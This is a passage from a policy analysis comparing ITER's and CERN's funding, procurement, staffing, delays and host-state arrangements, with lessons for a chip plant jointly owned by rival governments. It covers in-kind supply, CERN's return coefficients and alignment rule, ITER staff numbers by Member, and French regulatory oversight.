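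The changes that Director-General Pietro Barabaschi proposed after taking over in September 2022 support this reading. He wanted clearer lines of responsibility and incentives that suited the assembly of the machine. He also wanted specialists from the Domestic Agencies on site when crews installed the agencies' equipment, and a culture in which anyone in the project could report a technical problem early. The Council's chair backed stronger quality control at every stage of manufacture.

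The defects are a reason to worry about relying on delivery checks to protect a chip plant. The distortions were large enough for surveyors to measure, and there is no sign that anyone had tried to deceive the ITER Organization. A saboteur might change only a few transistors or a machine's software, and would try to hide the change from inspectors.

### Delays and their causes

An early plan had ITER producing its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. By the early 2010s the project was far behind. An independent assessment in 2013 was highly critical of its management, and in 2015 the Council appointed a new Director-General, Bernard Bigot. The common fund for design changes dates from the same year. In November 2016 the Council approved a new plan, or baseline, that moved first plasma to 2025, a delay of seven years by Nuclear Engineering International's dates.

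That plan failed too, and the Council's chair called it "no longer workable" in the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*. Barabaschi presented a replacement to the Council in June 2024. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) reported that experiments with deuterium alone would begin in 2035 under the new plan. Barabaschi estimated the additional cost at about €5 billion.

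| Plan | First experiments | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The 2024 plan delays the first experiments by nine years but deuterium–tritium operation by only four, so the setback is smaller than it first appears. Under the 2016 plan, the machine would have produced a brief first plasma in 2025 and then gone through several more stages of assembly. The 2024 plan merges some of those stages, so the machine will be much more complete when it starts.

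The ITER Organization blames the failure of the 2016 plan on the pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time and problems in assembling them. The pandemic closed factories and held up ships, but by 2022 it was affecting manufacturing much less. It also can't explain the seven-year delay that the Council had already accepted in 2016.

The difficulty of making the components, which any buyer would have struggled with, explains more of the delay than the in-kind arrangement does. In the 2022 annual report, Europe's five vacuum vessel sectors were between 84% and 98% complete, but the first did not reach the site until October 2024. *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the last arrived two years later. Fusion for Energy had to work with three companies, Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, to finish a piece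 that had looked nearly done years earlier.

The official explanations do not mention in-kind supply. That is not very strong evidence in its favour, because Council members who blamed it would be criticising their own Domestic Agencies and a system their governments insisted on.

The clearest drawback of contributing components instead of money is that design changes are harder to make. On an ordinary construction site, the owner can order a change and pay for it. At ITER, the engineers who want a change work for one organization, and a separate agency has to carry it out. A government that receives a fixed credit for its component has little reason to pay for a change that mainly helps someone else's component fit. The Members created a fund to deal with this problem in 2015, eight years after the treaty came into force.

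In the 2024 plan, for example, the ITER Organization decided to use a different armour material on the first wall. China, Russia and Europe are making the wall's panels, so the decision meant new work for their three Domestic Agencies. China's agency signed an agreement in 2024 to start testing how to join tungsten armour to its panels.

The ITER Organization values the reserve for the Domestic Agencies at €727 million, including payments from the earlier fund, and had paid or credited €265 million of this by the end of 2024. The full amount is about 3–4% of the estimated construction cost. It doesn't include the cost of duplicate production lines, or of time lost while agencies argued over who should pay, and there is no reliable figure for either.

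On this evidence, a single buyer would still have finished ITER late, though probably not as late. In-kind supply made the project slower to change its design and correct mistakes. The main reason for the delays is probably that the machine is extremely hard to build.

### Progress under the 2024 plan

Assembly has gone much better since the repairs. Crews lowered one completed module into the pit in April 2025 and another in June. By late November 2026, seven of the nine modules were in place. The sixth went in almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

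The ITER Organization also tracks two indices, which compare its progress and spending with the plan. Both were above 1.0, meaning better than planned, for 2024 and 2025, according to its *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). That plan dates from 2024, after the project knew about the defects, so the indices don't measure the years lost before then.

Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reported that all the large components for the core of the machine have reached the site. The risk that a Member will fail to deliver one has therefore passed. The Members still have to deliver many smaller or later parts, including most of the first wall. The United States expects to finish its hardware in December 2035, after research operation is due to begin.

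As the project moves from making parts to assembling them, it depends more on cash. The ITER Organization spent €269 million more than it took in during 2024, and its cash holdings fell from €809 million to €545 million. Two more such years would use up nearly all of the remainder. A government whose own companies have received ITER contracts for fifteen years may be less eager to pay for assembly work in France.

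A chip plant would reach that point much sooner, because it has to buy chemicals, electricity, spare parts and skilled engineers' time every day, and none of these would bring much work to companies in the owners' countries. Even if the owners contributed some of the original equipment, they would have to pay most of the running costs in cash.

### Cash contributions at CERN

CERN's convention ties each Member State's contribution to the size of its economy. Every three years the Council sets a scale based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years with statistics. Net national income is roughly what a country earns in a year after allowing for wear on its buildings and machines. A state with 20% of the members' combined income would pay about 20% of the budget. The Council can, by a two-thirds majority, cap the share any one state pays towards a programme or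 reduce the contribution of a state with a low income per person.

The six ITER Members outside Europe contribute equal shares of construction, regardless of income. India contributes the same share as the United States, whose economy is several times larger, so neither can claim a larger say because it contributes more. The United States and China might prefer equal shares of a chip plant for the same reason, even if smaller partners contributed according to their income.

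CERN also handles overruns differently. If CERN ordered the component from the earlier example and its price rose from €100 million to €200 million, the whole €200 million would appear in CERN's accounts. A state that paid 20% of the budget would bear €20 million of the increase. Every Member State would therefore know about the overrun and have a reason to ask why it had happened. CERN's managers could also change the design or look for another supplier without negotiating with a government agency that had promised to make the part. The drawback for governments is that their money may go to companies in other countries, so CERN combines competitive tendering with rules on how it shares out contracts.

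CERN accepts components instead of money, mainly from non-member countries. For the Large Hadron Collider, Fermilab in the United States and the KEK laboratory in Japan built magnets that focus the beams just before they collide. The Budker Institute in Novosibirsk, Russia, built magnets for the lines that carry the beams to the ring. CERN could not bill these countries based on national income, and their governments preferred to support their own laboratories. The Member States still paid for most of the accelerator in cash, and CERN remained in charge of the design.

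This is a better model for a chip plant than ITER's. The owners would pay into a common budget, and a joint team would choose the equipment, buy it and follow it from the factory to the plant. Neither government would automatically supply any machine. If only one country's companies made a particular machine, the other country would still have to inspect it very carefully. But the joint team could choose which unit to buy and when, which would make it harder to prepare a doctored one in advance.

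### When a member pays late

ITER has had few problems with unpaid cash contributions in recent years. Russia was the only Member that owed any at the end of both 2023 and 2024, according to the ITER Organization. The United States, India, China, South Korea and Euratom had overpaid, some slightly and others substantially.

Russia owed the ITER Organization €8.5 million at the end of 2023 and €22.7 million a year later. Russia had sent the money in December 2024, but the bank transfer failed "for compliance reasons". Western sanctions were making payments from Russia difficult at the time. The ITER Organization expected to receive the money early in 2025.

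The sum was more than half of what Russia owed for 2024. Under CERN's rule on arrears, Russia would have kept its vote unless its debt exceeded two years' contributions, or about €92 million. A state that stopped paying CERN altogether could keep voting for about two years. After that it would lose its vote automatically unless the Council made an exception, and two-thirds of the Member States could vote to expel it.

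ITER's treaty provides for neither penalty. The ITER Organization can keep asking for the money, take the matter to mediation and draw on its reserves in the meantime. It could probably manage for some time without one-eleventh of its cash.

A missing component is much harder to replace than a missing payment. The ITER Organization can withhold credit from a Member that delivers late, but this may not matter to a government that has decided to stop cooperating. Under Article 6 of the treaty, the Council needs the consent of the Members concerned to change who supplies a part, so a Member that is holding up the project can also refuse to let another supplier take over. At a chip plant, an owner with the same right could stop production by failing to send a spare part that only it was allowed to supply.

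## Dividing contracts and staff posts among the members

CERN spent 633 million Swiss francs on purchases in 2025, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. To spread that money among contributing countries, CERN keeps a score for each one and gives bidders from low-scoring countries a second chance to win contracts.

ITER's Members divided most of the work in advance by agreeing who would build which part, which left the ITER Organization with fewer contracts to award. The organization also has about 1,100 staff posts, which its treaty links to the Members' contributions.

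### How CERN scores each country

A country's return coefficient is its percentage share of the value of CERN's contracts divided by its percentage share of the budget. If a country pays 10% of the budget and its companies win 6% of the supply contracts by value, its coefficient is 0.6.

CERN calculates one coefficient for supplies and another for long-term services on its site, such as cleaning, maintenance and transport. Each covers the previous four calendar years. For supplies, CERN calls a country well balanced if it scores 1.0 or more and poorly balanced if it scores less. For services the threshold is 0.4, and only about a quarter of the countries reach it. CERN probably set a lower threshold for services because a company near Geneva can send electricians to the site every day much more easily than a company in Finland can.

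The coefficients leave out electricity and other utilities, purchases made with outside funds, and anything from a country outside CERN's membership. Associate Member States have coefficients too, but each also has a yearly ceiling on what its companies can win. Once an Associate reaches its ceiling, CERN treats it as well balanced.

CERN counts only purchases from its members, so their shares of the contracts add up to 100%, as do their shares of the budget. The average coefficient (share of contracts divided by share of the budget), weighted by contributions, must therefore be about 1.0, and one country can score above that only if another scores below it. Suppose a country next to the laboratory pays 15% of the budget and wins 40% of the contracts, giving it a coefficient of about 2.7. The others pay 85% and win 60%, so they average about 0.7, and most of them will be poorly balanced however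 fairly CERN treats them.

A product's nationality depends on where a company made it or last substantially transformed it. A circuit board that a Polish factory assembled from Chinese components could therefore count as Polish. This rule is good enough for sharing out money, but the owners of a chip plant would also need to know where the components came from.

### Matching the lowest bid

CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) sets out an "alignment rule" for contracts above 100,000 francs. If the lowest bid from a qualified company offers goods from a poorly balanced country, that company wins. If the goods come from a well-balanced country, CERN gives the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries, in order, the chance to match the lowest price, provided their bids were within 20% of it.

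Here are four invented bids for the same equipment. The countries' statuses are the real ones for supplies until February 2027.

| Origin of the goods | Status | Bid in francs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Well balanced | 1,000,000 | Wins only if the German and Polish bidders both refuse to match |
| Italy | Well balanced | 1,050,000 | Gets no chance to match |
| Germany | Poorly balanced | 1,120,000 | Gets the first chance to match 1,000,000 |
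| Poland | Poorly balanced | 1,180,000 | Gets the second chance |

The German and Polish bids both qualify because they are below 1.2 million francs. If the German company agrees to supply the equipment for a million francs, it gets the contract, although it originally asked for more than either the French or the Italian company.

CERN pays a million francs whoever wins, so the alignment rule costs it nothing on that contract. But the French company may lose despite preparing the best bid. Over time, companies in its position may stop bidding, while companies from poorly balanced countries can start with slightly high bids. *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, a presentation by Lara, CERN's head of procurement, reported a fall in the number of bids but attributed it to slow procedures for small contracts, not the alignment rule.

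Other rules also help to spread the work:

- A joint bid counts as coming from poorly balanced countries if at least 60% of its value originates there. The French company could protect itself by having most of the equipment made in Germany.
- CERN normally ranks bids without transport costs, which helps distant countries. It ranks them by delivered price only if the bid that is cheapest before transport would cost over 10% more, once delivered, than the cheapest delivered bid.
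- CERN can split a contract where this is technically feasible. In the example, it could ask the German and Polish companies to come as close as they can to a million francs, divide the work between them and leave the French company with nothing.

CERN must also question any bid that looks abnormally low, and reject it if the bidder can't justify the price. A government that wanted its own equipment inside a chip plant could subsidise a company to underbid everyone else. The alignment rule would make this easier, because the company could let a competitor submit the lowest bid and then match it.

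A rule that steers contracts towards one country would be safer for purchases such as office furniture or building work, provided that inspectors checked the finished rooms. For the machines that print and test the chips, the supplier's nationality matters for security, and the rule would make it harder to choose suppliers on that basis.

### How evenly CERN spreads its contracts

CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 24 of the 36 full and Associate Member States as poorly balanced for supplies, including 18 of the 25 full members. The list that applied for most of 2025 also had 24 countries, and the one before it had 26.

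The number of countries that get very little back is a more useful measure than the number that get less than their share, because the arithmetic makes a long list of the latter likely. CERN aimed to have no more than three countries with a return coefficient below 0.4 for supplies by the end of 2025. Only Norway and Israel were below that level on a four-year average, and CERN had already met the target in 2024.

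The lists change from year to year. Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic and Ukraine left the poorly balanced list in March 2025, while Austria and Lithuania joined it. One large order can raise a small country's coefficient for four years, so a higher coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the country's industry has become more competitive.

Germany, CERN's largest contributor, and the United Kingdom have both been on all three lists, and both remain members. Governments evidently accept getting back less than they put in, at least when they value the research and the gap is not too wide.

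CERN has a stronger tool than alignment, called limited tendering, in which it invites only companies offering goods or services from countries with low coefficients. Until 2024 it could do this only for countries with coefficients below 0.4. According to figures from Lara, from 2018 to 2023 CERN used limited tendering in 31 of 746 price enquiries, the simpler procedure for smaller purchases, and in 7 of 466 formal invitations to tender. This was about 3% of the total, too little to explain much of the improvement.

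The old limit also produced what Lara called a "yo-yo effect". When a country rose above 0.4, CERN could no longer favour its companies in this way, so the country might fall back below the limit. Favouring companies also became less effective as more countries rose above 0.4, because fewer eligible companies were left to compete for each contract.

The CERN Council changed the rule in June 2024. According to CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering*, CERN may now restrict a tender to the 12 countries with the lowest coefficients, whatever those coefficients are, if it expects enough competition. There will always be 12 such countries, so CERN can keep restricting tenders even as the coefficients rise.

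The same reform doubled most of the contract values at which CERN must follow stricter procedures. Hartley's *Streamlined procurement now helps us all* reports that CERN had not raised them since 1965, although Swiss prices had increased fivefold.

| Requirement | Before the reform | Since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Three bids | From 5,000 francs | From 10,000 francs |
| Market survey and formal tender | From 200,000 | From 400,000 |
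| Finance Committee approval of a competitive tender | From 750,000 | From 1,500,000 |
| Finance Committee approval of a purchase without competition | From 200,000 | From 200,000 |

A formal tender takes nine months on average, and a price enquiry typically takes three. In 2025 CERN used price enquiries for 65 purchases that would have needed a formal tender under the old rules. The change also eased the load on the buying department, where, by Lara's account, each person was handling twice as many procedures as in 2019 and some had burned out.

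The Council did not change the rule that purchases of 200,000 francs or more made without competition need the Finance Committee's approval. The owners of a chip plant would want a similar check, because some of the most important machines in an advanced fab have only one maker, and the owners would have no competing bid to help them judge whether the price and terms were reasonable.

No system for sharing out contracts can help when the members have no suitable supplier. CERN's upgraded detectors need radiation-resistant chips, which are made by large commercial fabs. According to the 2025 procurement report, CERN is closely monitoring the political situation around the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC because of its importance for chip production. Taiwan is not part of CERN, so buying chips from TSMC does not raise any member's coefficient.

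Besides its political benefit, spreading the work among several suppliers protects a project if one of them fails. In 2025 the company assembling complicated circuits for one of CERN's detectors stopped work, and CERN had to find replacements quickly. For other detector parts, CERN's contracts allow it to move orders to another supplier if the first has trouble with quality or deadlines. A chip plant with two suppliers of the same chemical could likewise move its orders to one if sanctions stopped the other.

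Companies that fail to win a contract have limited ways to challenge the decision. Carayon (2024) told Latvian businesses in *Doing Business with CERN* that CERN writes its own procurement rules. A company that thought CERN had broken those rules would find it hard to sue because of CERN's immunity, and would probably ask its government to complain. A contract dispute at a facility owned by rival states could become a diplomatic dispute in the same way.

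### ITER's own contracts

The ITER Organization buys the components and services that the Members don't supply. These include some of the cooling, heating and measuring equipment, some tools, part of the tritium plant, and assembly of the machine. The Organization invites bids from companies in the Members' countries, and the Domestic Agencies help it find candidates.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* leaves the rules for awarding contracts to regulations that the Council adopts unanimously. Any Member can therefore block a rule change that would help another Member's companies. The preamble provides for sharing benefits other than scientific ones "on an equitable basis" but gives no formula.

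One of the largest assembly contracts belongs to a consortium in which China Nuclear Power Engineering is a major partner. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general, described the arrangement to Xinhua and said the Chinese work had exceeded the project's hopes on both time and cost (*La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion*, 2026). He was unlikely to criticise a Chinese contractor to a Chinese state news agency, but his praise fits the past year, in which assembly has run months ahead of schedule.

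A Chinese company is helping to assemble ITER in France from parts made in the United States, Russia, Japan and elsewhere. This is one of ITER's more encouraging precedents because it shows that a rival's company can win an important contract and do the job well.

Giving the same job to a rival's company would be much riskier at a chip plant. The crew that installs a machine takes off its covers, connects it to the network and loads its software, often over several weeks, so it has as good an opportunity to tamper with the machine as the people who built it. The owners could still hire the best installer, whatever its nationality, but engineers from the other side would have to watch the whole job.

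### Who works for the ITER Organization

Under Article 7 of the ITER treaty, the Director-General appoints staff on the basis of their qualifications, but must also consider whether each Member's share of posts is "adequate" relative to its contribution. The treaty sets no quota and does not define "adequate". Appointments last up to five years and are renewable.

Slides for the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School give the numbers for March 2026, when the organisation had 1,091 staff. The last column shows how many staff each Member would have if posts were divided in proportion to shares of construction cost.

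| Member | Staff | Share of staff | Share of construction cost | Staff in proportion to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (Euratom) | 684 | 62.7% | 45.5% | 496 |
| Russia | 103 | 9.4% | 9.1% | 99 |
| China | 100 | 9.2% | 9.1% | 99 |
| South Korea | 73 | 6.7% | 9.1% | 99 |
| Japan | 58 | 5.3% | 9.1% | 99 |
| United States | 41 | 3.8% | 9.1% | 99 |
| India | 19 | 1.7% | 9.1% | 99 |

The remaining 13 people come from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, none of which is now an ITER Member or an EU country. In 2023, the Council approved including British staff. Loarte (2026), in *WAAS Talks on Science for Human Security*, gives a slightly different count, with 681 Europeans and 16 Indians. Both counts predate the staff cuts of summer 2026.

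Europe has nearly 190 more posts than its share of the cost would give it. The simplest explanation is that the jobs are in Europe. Europeans sent 63% of the applications in 2025 (2,147 of 3,386), according to the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). Their share of the staff is almost the same. About a fifth of the posts are support jobs, and few people would move their family from Seoul or Delhi for one.

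To narrow the gap, the organisation has simplified applications, opened posts to people earlier in their careers and improved benefits for expatriates and parents. Of the 58 people who joined in 2025, 69% came from Members outside Europe, although only 37% of applications did. An applicant from outside Europe was therefore nearly four times as likely to get a job as a European one. The two groups may have applied for different kinds of posts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that nationality affected hiring.

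Europe's share of the staff is falling only slowly toward its share of the cost, because few people leave. The number of Europeans fell by 15 during 2025. At that rate, it would take more than twelve years for the two shares to match.

India is further below its share of staff posts than any other Member. Six Indian staff left in 2025, and India had 19 at the end of the year. But India sends most of its people as ITER project associates, who come from a laboratory or other institute in a Member's country and can stay for up to six years. At the end of 2025, 152 of the 219 associates were Indian. Counting staff and associates together, India had 171 people at ITER, more than any other Member except Europe.

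This doesn't explain the American gap, since none of the associates was American. The United States had 49 staff in 2020, 36 in 2022 and 42 at the end of 2025. Distance doesn't explain much of it either, because China and South Korea are just as far away. American fusion engineers may have better-paid work at home, including at private fusion companies.

Japan also remains below its share of posts, even though the bargain over ITER's site promised it extra ones. But its staff numbers have risen from 35 in 2020 to 58. Russia's rose from 59 to 103 over the same period, despite the war in Ukraine. Only two Russians and three Chinese left the staff in 2025, compared with four Americans, from a much smaller group.

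Governments can also fill posts through secondment, lending their own employees to the ITER Organization for a time, but this accounted for only five of the 1,092 staff at the end of 2025. South Korea's government also pays for up to three research posts a year that are open only to Koreans.

ITER can function with 100 Chinese staff and 41 Americans because neither country relies on its staff to watch the other. A chip plant would need a stricter rule. Suppose its owners identified 15 steps at which someone could alter a chip, and the plant needed four crews to run day and night. Each side would then need 60 engineers to keep one person at every step at all times, more than all the Americans at ITER. The owners would have to agree on posts at each step, because equal staff numbers overall could still leave one side with nobody in the room where the masks are kept.

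### Staff and visitors at CERN

CERN also takes nationality into account, recruiting its staff mainly from its Member States, with some openings for nationals of Associate Member States and limited exceptions for other countries. The rule gives governments something in return for their contributions, though it is not a quota.

Most of the people who do research at CERN are not on its staff. CERN employs roughly 2,700 staff, while some 12,000 visiting scientists use its facilities, or about four visitors for every member of staff. Universities and institutes around the world employ the visitors, who can usually come because their institute belongs to an experiment. ITER, which is still under construction, has five members of staff for every project associate.

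CERN's openness would be a poor model for a chip plant, though it has done a great deal for science and for relations between countries. CERN has few secrets to keep from its visitors, but every visitor to a chip plant would need an escort because they might copy a secret key or alter a machine.

### Can staff be independent of their governments?

Under ITER's treaty, the Director-General and the staff have duties that are "exclusively international in character". They may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and the Members may not try to influence them. CERN's convention has a similar rule. If an official in Washington asked an American engineer at ITER to delay the approval of a Chinese component, the engineer would have to refuse, and the United States would have broken the treaty by asking.

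The ITER Organization has some ways to protect its staff's independence. It pays them itself, at a total cost of €191 million in 2025, so a government can't stop an employee's salary. The Director-General supervises the staff and could dismiss someone who took orders from outside, or decline to renew their contract.

A government's orders to an engineer can be hard to detect. A private conversation leaves little trace, and an engineer who delays a test on a government's orders may look just like one who is being careful. If the Director-General did find proof, the organisation could punish the engineer but not the government, because the treaty has no penalty for a Member that gives such orders. The other Members could only complain or ask for mediation.

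A government also has influence over its citizens that no employer can remove. It may control their security clearances, fund the laboratories where they hope to work next, or have power over their families. ITER's five-year terms probably increase this influence, because people who may soon need a job at home have good reason to please their governments. Permanent contracts would make staff less dependent on their governments but also make it harder to remove someone who was secretly working for one.

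Independence is harder to ensure among people on loan. Seconded staff have the same duty of independence as other staff, but they expect to return to the employer that sent them. The ITER Organization does not count project associates as staff, so any similar duty would have to come from the agreements with their home institutes. The same is true of CERN's visitors, who take direction from the universities that pay them.

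The staff cuts of 2026 revealed another weakness. According to Renouveau & Démocratie, the Council approved new staff regulations at its June meeting, and they took effect on 1 July. For people whose posts are abolished, the new regulations cut the notice period from six months to four and the maximum compensation from twelve months' pay to eight. Someone with twelve years' service lost a third of the combined notice and compensation. The ITER Organization confirmed the dismissals under the new terms on 31 July, and the contracts were due to end on 30 November.

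The union also objects to a message of 31 July in which, it says, the Director-General repeatedly mentioned disciplinary proceedings and told staff not to disclose the circumstances of the dismissals. This account comes from a union that opposes the cuts, but the change in the regulations shows how quickly governments can weaken the job security of international staff when they all agree. The unanimity requirement would at least stop one government from changing the regulations to punish an engineer who displeased it.

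An engineer at a chip plant who found an altered mask would need stronger protection, because the discovery might embarrass one owner, threaten the AI agreement and give several governments a reason to want it kept quiet. The engineer would need the right to report it directly to every owner, and a contract that no manager could end in retaliation.

Making all the staff at such a plant fully independent might not be desirable, because each government would want some people there who were loyal to it and would report what they saw. A rule like Article 7 would hinder this by barring a government from instructing its own citizens on the staff to examine a particular machine.

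The owners could solve this by separating operation from inspection. International staff, with a duty like the one in Article 7, would operate the machines. National inspectors would have the right to watch every step and examine the records, but not to touch the equipment. They would answer openly to their own governments, so neither government would have to pretend that its inspectors were neutral.

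## What the host state provides and controls

The owners of a shared plant can watch one another inside it, but the host country controls the police, customs and electricity grid outside it. ITER's Members argued for 18 months over which country would be the host. CERN has two host states, France and Switzerland, and their border runs through its site.

### How France won ITER

Canada, Spain, France and Japan all offered to host ITER. Canada soon dropped out, and in November 2003 the EU's governments chose the French site, Cadarache in Provence, over the Spanish one. Spain got the headquarters of Europe's Domestic Agency in return, according to Birraux's 2008 report to the French National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*.

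That left Cadarache against Rokkasho in northern Japan. Russia and China backed the European site, and the United States and South Korea backed the Japanese one. Japan offered to pay half the total cost, so the EU asked France to raise its own contribution. Ministers finally agreed on Cadarache in Moscow on 28 June 2005, after Euratom and Japan had settled what the host would do for the side that gave way. According to the European Commission, Euratom made Japan four promises:

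- Euratom and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion projects in Japan.
- Japanese suppliers would take over some of the components Europe had been due to provide, worth about 10% of ITER's construction cost.
- Euratom would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General.
- Japan could have more staff posts than its share of the cost would justify.

The joint projects included an upgrade of Japan's own large tokamak, prototypes for a plant to test fusion materials, and a computing centre. According to Birraux, the deal also gave Japan 20% of the industrial contracts and 20% of the posts on the project team, about twice its share of the cost.

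Europe kept the promises it could carry out by itself. The first Director-General, Kaname Ikeda, was Japanese, and Europe transferred some of its work to Japan. Japan was also promised a fifth of the staff posts, but most of these were never filled by Japanese staff. A fifth of the staff in March 2026 would have been 218 people, nearly four times as many as Japan had there. A government that accepts posts as compensation takes a risk, because it has to find people willing to move abroad to fill them.

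Hosting was expensive for France as well as for Euratom. Birraux gave these figures in 2008, when the estimated construction cost was €5.5 billion:

| French commitment | € million |
|---|---|
| Construction of ITER | 496 |
| Joint projects in Japan (maximum) | 169.5 |
| Preparing the site | 206 |
| Total | 871.5 |

France alone was therefore due to pay as much towards construction as the United States or China. It expected to pay another €426 million for operating, deactivating and dismantling the machine. In return, it hoped for about 3,000 extra jobs in the wider economy during construction.

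The bargain worked because Japan mainly wanted things that Europe could divide and hand over, such as contracts, research money and a senior post. The loser in a contest to host a chip plant would instead fear what its rival could do with control of the site, and contracts would not reduce that danger. None of the candidate sites for ITER was in the United States, Russia or China, and the owners of a chip plant would probably also have to choose a third country.

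### What the host has to supply

The ITER treaty makes Euratom, as the Host Party, responsible for supporting the site. Euratom delegated this work to France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, which acquired about 180 hectares next to its own research centre, according to the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School. Euratom is still responsible if the CEA fails to do it.

An annex to the treaty, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), lists what the host must provide.

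| | What the host must provide |
|---|---|
| Land | A free site with room for the buildings to expand |
| Transport | Roads and bridges that can take the largest components, and haulage from the port of Marseille |
| Electricity | Up to 500 megawatts in pulses, and 120 megawatts continuously |
| Cooling | Enough water to carry away 450 megawatts of heat on average |
| Communications | High-capacity computer and telephone links |
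| Education | An international school for the children of staff |

Some components weighed 900 tonnes or stood 11 metres high on their transporters, so France had to create a special road route from the coast. It put the school in the nearby town of Manosque. The host must also arrange everyday services, including medical care, emergency services, security alarms, radioactive waste disposal, buses, a cafeteria and gardening. It either pays for these itself or charges the project what they cost.

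The host must provide all this for as long as the treaty lasts, but the treaty sets no penalty for failing to. If France cut off the electricity, the other Members could ask for consultation and then mediation. France has little reason to cut off a machine it has helped to pay for, and Euratom, which can never withdraw, has even less.

A chip plant would be more exposed because it would need electricity and very pure water day and night. The host could stop production by cutting off either, without entering the site. Generators and storage tanks on the site would help for a while. The owners could also keep a stock of finished chips, which would give them time to settle a dispute before data centres ran short.

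### Immunity from French courts

France takes part in ITER through Euratom and is not itself a party to the treaty. The ITER Organization explains that it therefore signed a separate Headquarters Agreement with the French government in November 2007. The agreement came into force in April 2008 and lasts as long as the treaty. The full text is in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008 portant publication de l’accord* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008).

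ITER's buildings, archives and documents are inviolable, so French officials normally need the Director-General's consent to enter. French courts cannot hear a case against the organisation or enforce a judgment against it, and nobody may requisition, confiscate or expropriate its property. A company that won a claim against the Russian government could try to collect by seizing Russian assets in France, but it could not take the magnet that Russia built for ITER, because the magnet belongs to the ITER Organization.

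ITER's legal immunity has a few exceptions. People can sue over accidents involving its vehicles, and creditors with a final court order can collect staff members' debts from their salaries. Courts can also enforce arbitration awards. A supplier therefore needs an arbitration clause in its contract to pursue an unpaid bill, because it can't take the organisation to an ordinary court.

Staff have immunity for what they say, write and do as part of their jobs, even after they leave. This protects French staff from French courts too. The Director-General and the principal deputy have the same immunities as ambassadors.

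France cannot waive any of these immunities by itself. The ITER Council must decide unanimously whether to waive immunity for the organisation and its staff, and each Member decides for its own representatives on the Council. The treaty requires a waiver if immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the interests the immunity protects, but the Council or the Member concerned judges whether a case meets that test.

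Most of these protections would suit a chip plant. A host that could seize equipment under a court order could easily obtain its rival's secrets. But the rules for Council representatives would need to change, because representatives can receive documents in sealed bags and nobody may seize their personal luggage. These privileges do no harm at a physics laboratory, but at a chip plant they could help a representative leave with a copied cryptographic key. The owners would have to let guards search everyone leaving the most sensitive rooms, whatever their rank.

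### Where French law still applies

Under Article 14 of the ITER treaty, the organisation must obey French law on public health, workplace safety, nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and protection against malicious acts. Immunity does not reduce the duty of the organisation, the Director-General or the staff to follow those laws (Article 12).

French officials can therefore enter the ITER site to inspect it. The ITER Headquarters Agreement provides for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, some of them unannounced. The Director-General counts as having consented to these in advance. France can carry out more inspections if it finds a problem. It carried out five inspections in 2025, according to ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority.

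If the ITER Organization and France disagree about whether the organisation is obeying these laws, France first tells it what to correct and sets a deadline. If they still disagree, France can impose temporary measures, and in an emergency it can order the facility to stop operating. It can act immediately if there is serious and imminent danger. Either side can take the dispute to arbitration without the other's consent, which ITER's Members cannot do in disputes among themselves. But the machine might stand idle during arbitration.

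The Host Party, Euratom, must also agree to any Council decision on matters covered by Article 14, so the other six Members cannot outvote it on safety as they can on an annual budget.

The rule on malicious acts would matter most at a chip plant, since it covers sabotage. The ITER organisation must immediately report to the French authorities any event that may be connected to a malicious act or may affect the security of the site. The Headquarters Agreement does not require it to tell the other Members at the same time. If a chip plant had the same rule, the host would be the first government to hear about an altered mask, even though it might be the government that altered it. The plant would need to report to every owner at the same time.

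France may also classify information about how the site is protected, and a separate protocol controls what the ITER Organization can do with it. The owners of a chip plant would find it hard to accept a security system if only the host knew its details.

The Headquarters Agreement contains one useful restraint on changes in the law. If a change in French law raises the cost of dismantling ITER before France takes over the site, France has to cover the increase, unless the change follows from new international standards. The ITER Organization pays for increases caused by changes in ITER's design or schedule. A similar rule for the running costs of a chip plant would make it expensive for the host to use new regulations to pressure the other owners.

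### The French regulator stops assembly

In November 2013 ASN, then France's nuclear safety authority, told the ITER Organization that it would need permission before assembling the core of the machine. Such a step is called a hold point. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*, crews could not weld the first two sections of the vacuum vessel together until ASN agreed, because engineers regarded that step as irreversible.

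The ITER Organization applied on 1 February 2021. ASN had a year to decide and refused a week before the deadline, in a letter published as *Iter INB no 174* (2022). ASN had three main concerns.

One concern was weight. The ITER machine's building stands on a concrete slab 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick. ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, had allowed builders to pour the part under the machine in 2014, but wanted proof before assembly that the slab could carry everything planned for it. The engineers could not give a final weight because the design was still changing and they had not finished the heavy radiation shielding. Part of the slab had also separated from some of the bearings that protect it from earthquakes.

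ASN was also not satisfied that workers would be safe from radiation. ITER's maps of radiation levels did not properly account for materials that would become radioactive over time, and the planned operation would produce more neutrons than the design limit allowed.

The third concern was that the shape of the first two vessel sectors did not match the design, so the planned welding methods might not work. ASN urged the ITER Organization to do nothing to those sectors that would be hard to reverse. It recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and asked for a new application once the design was final.

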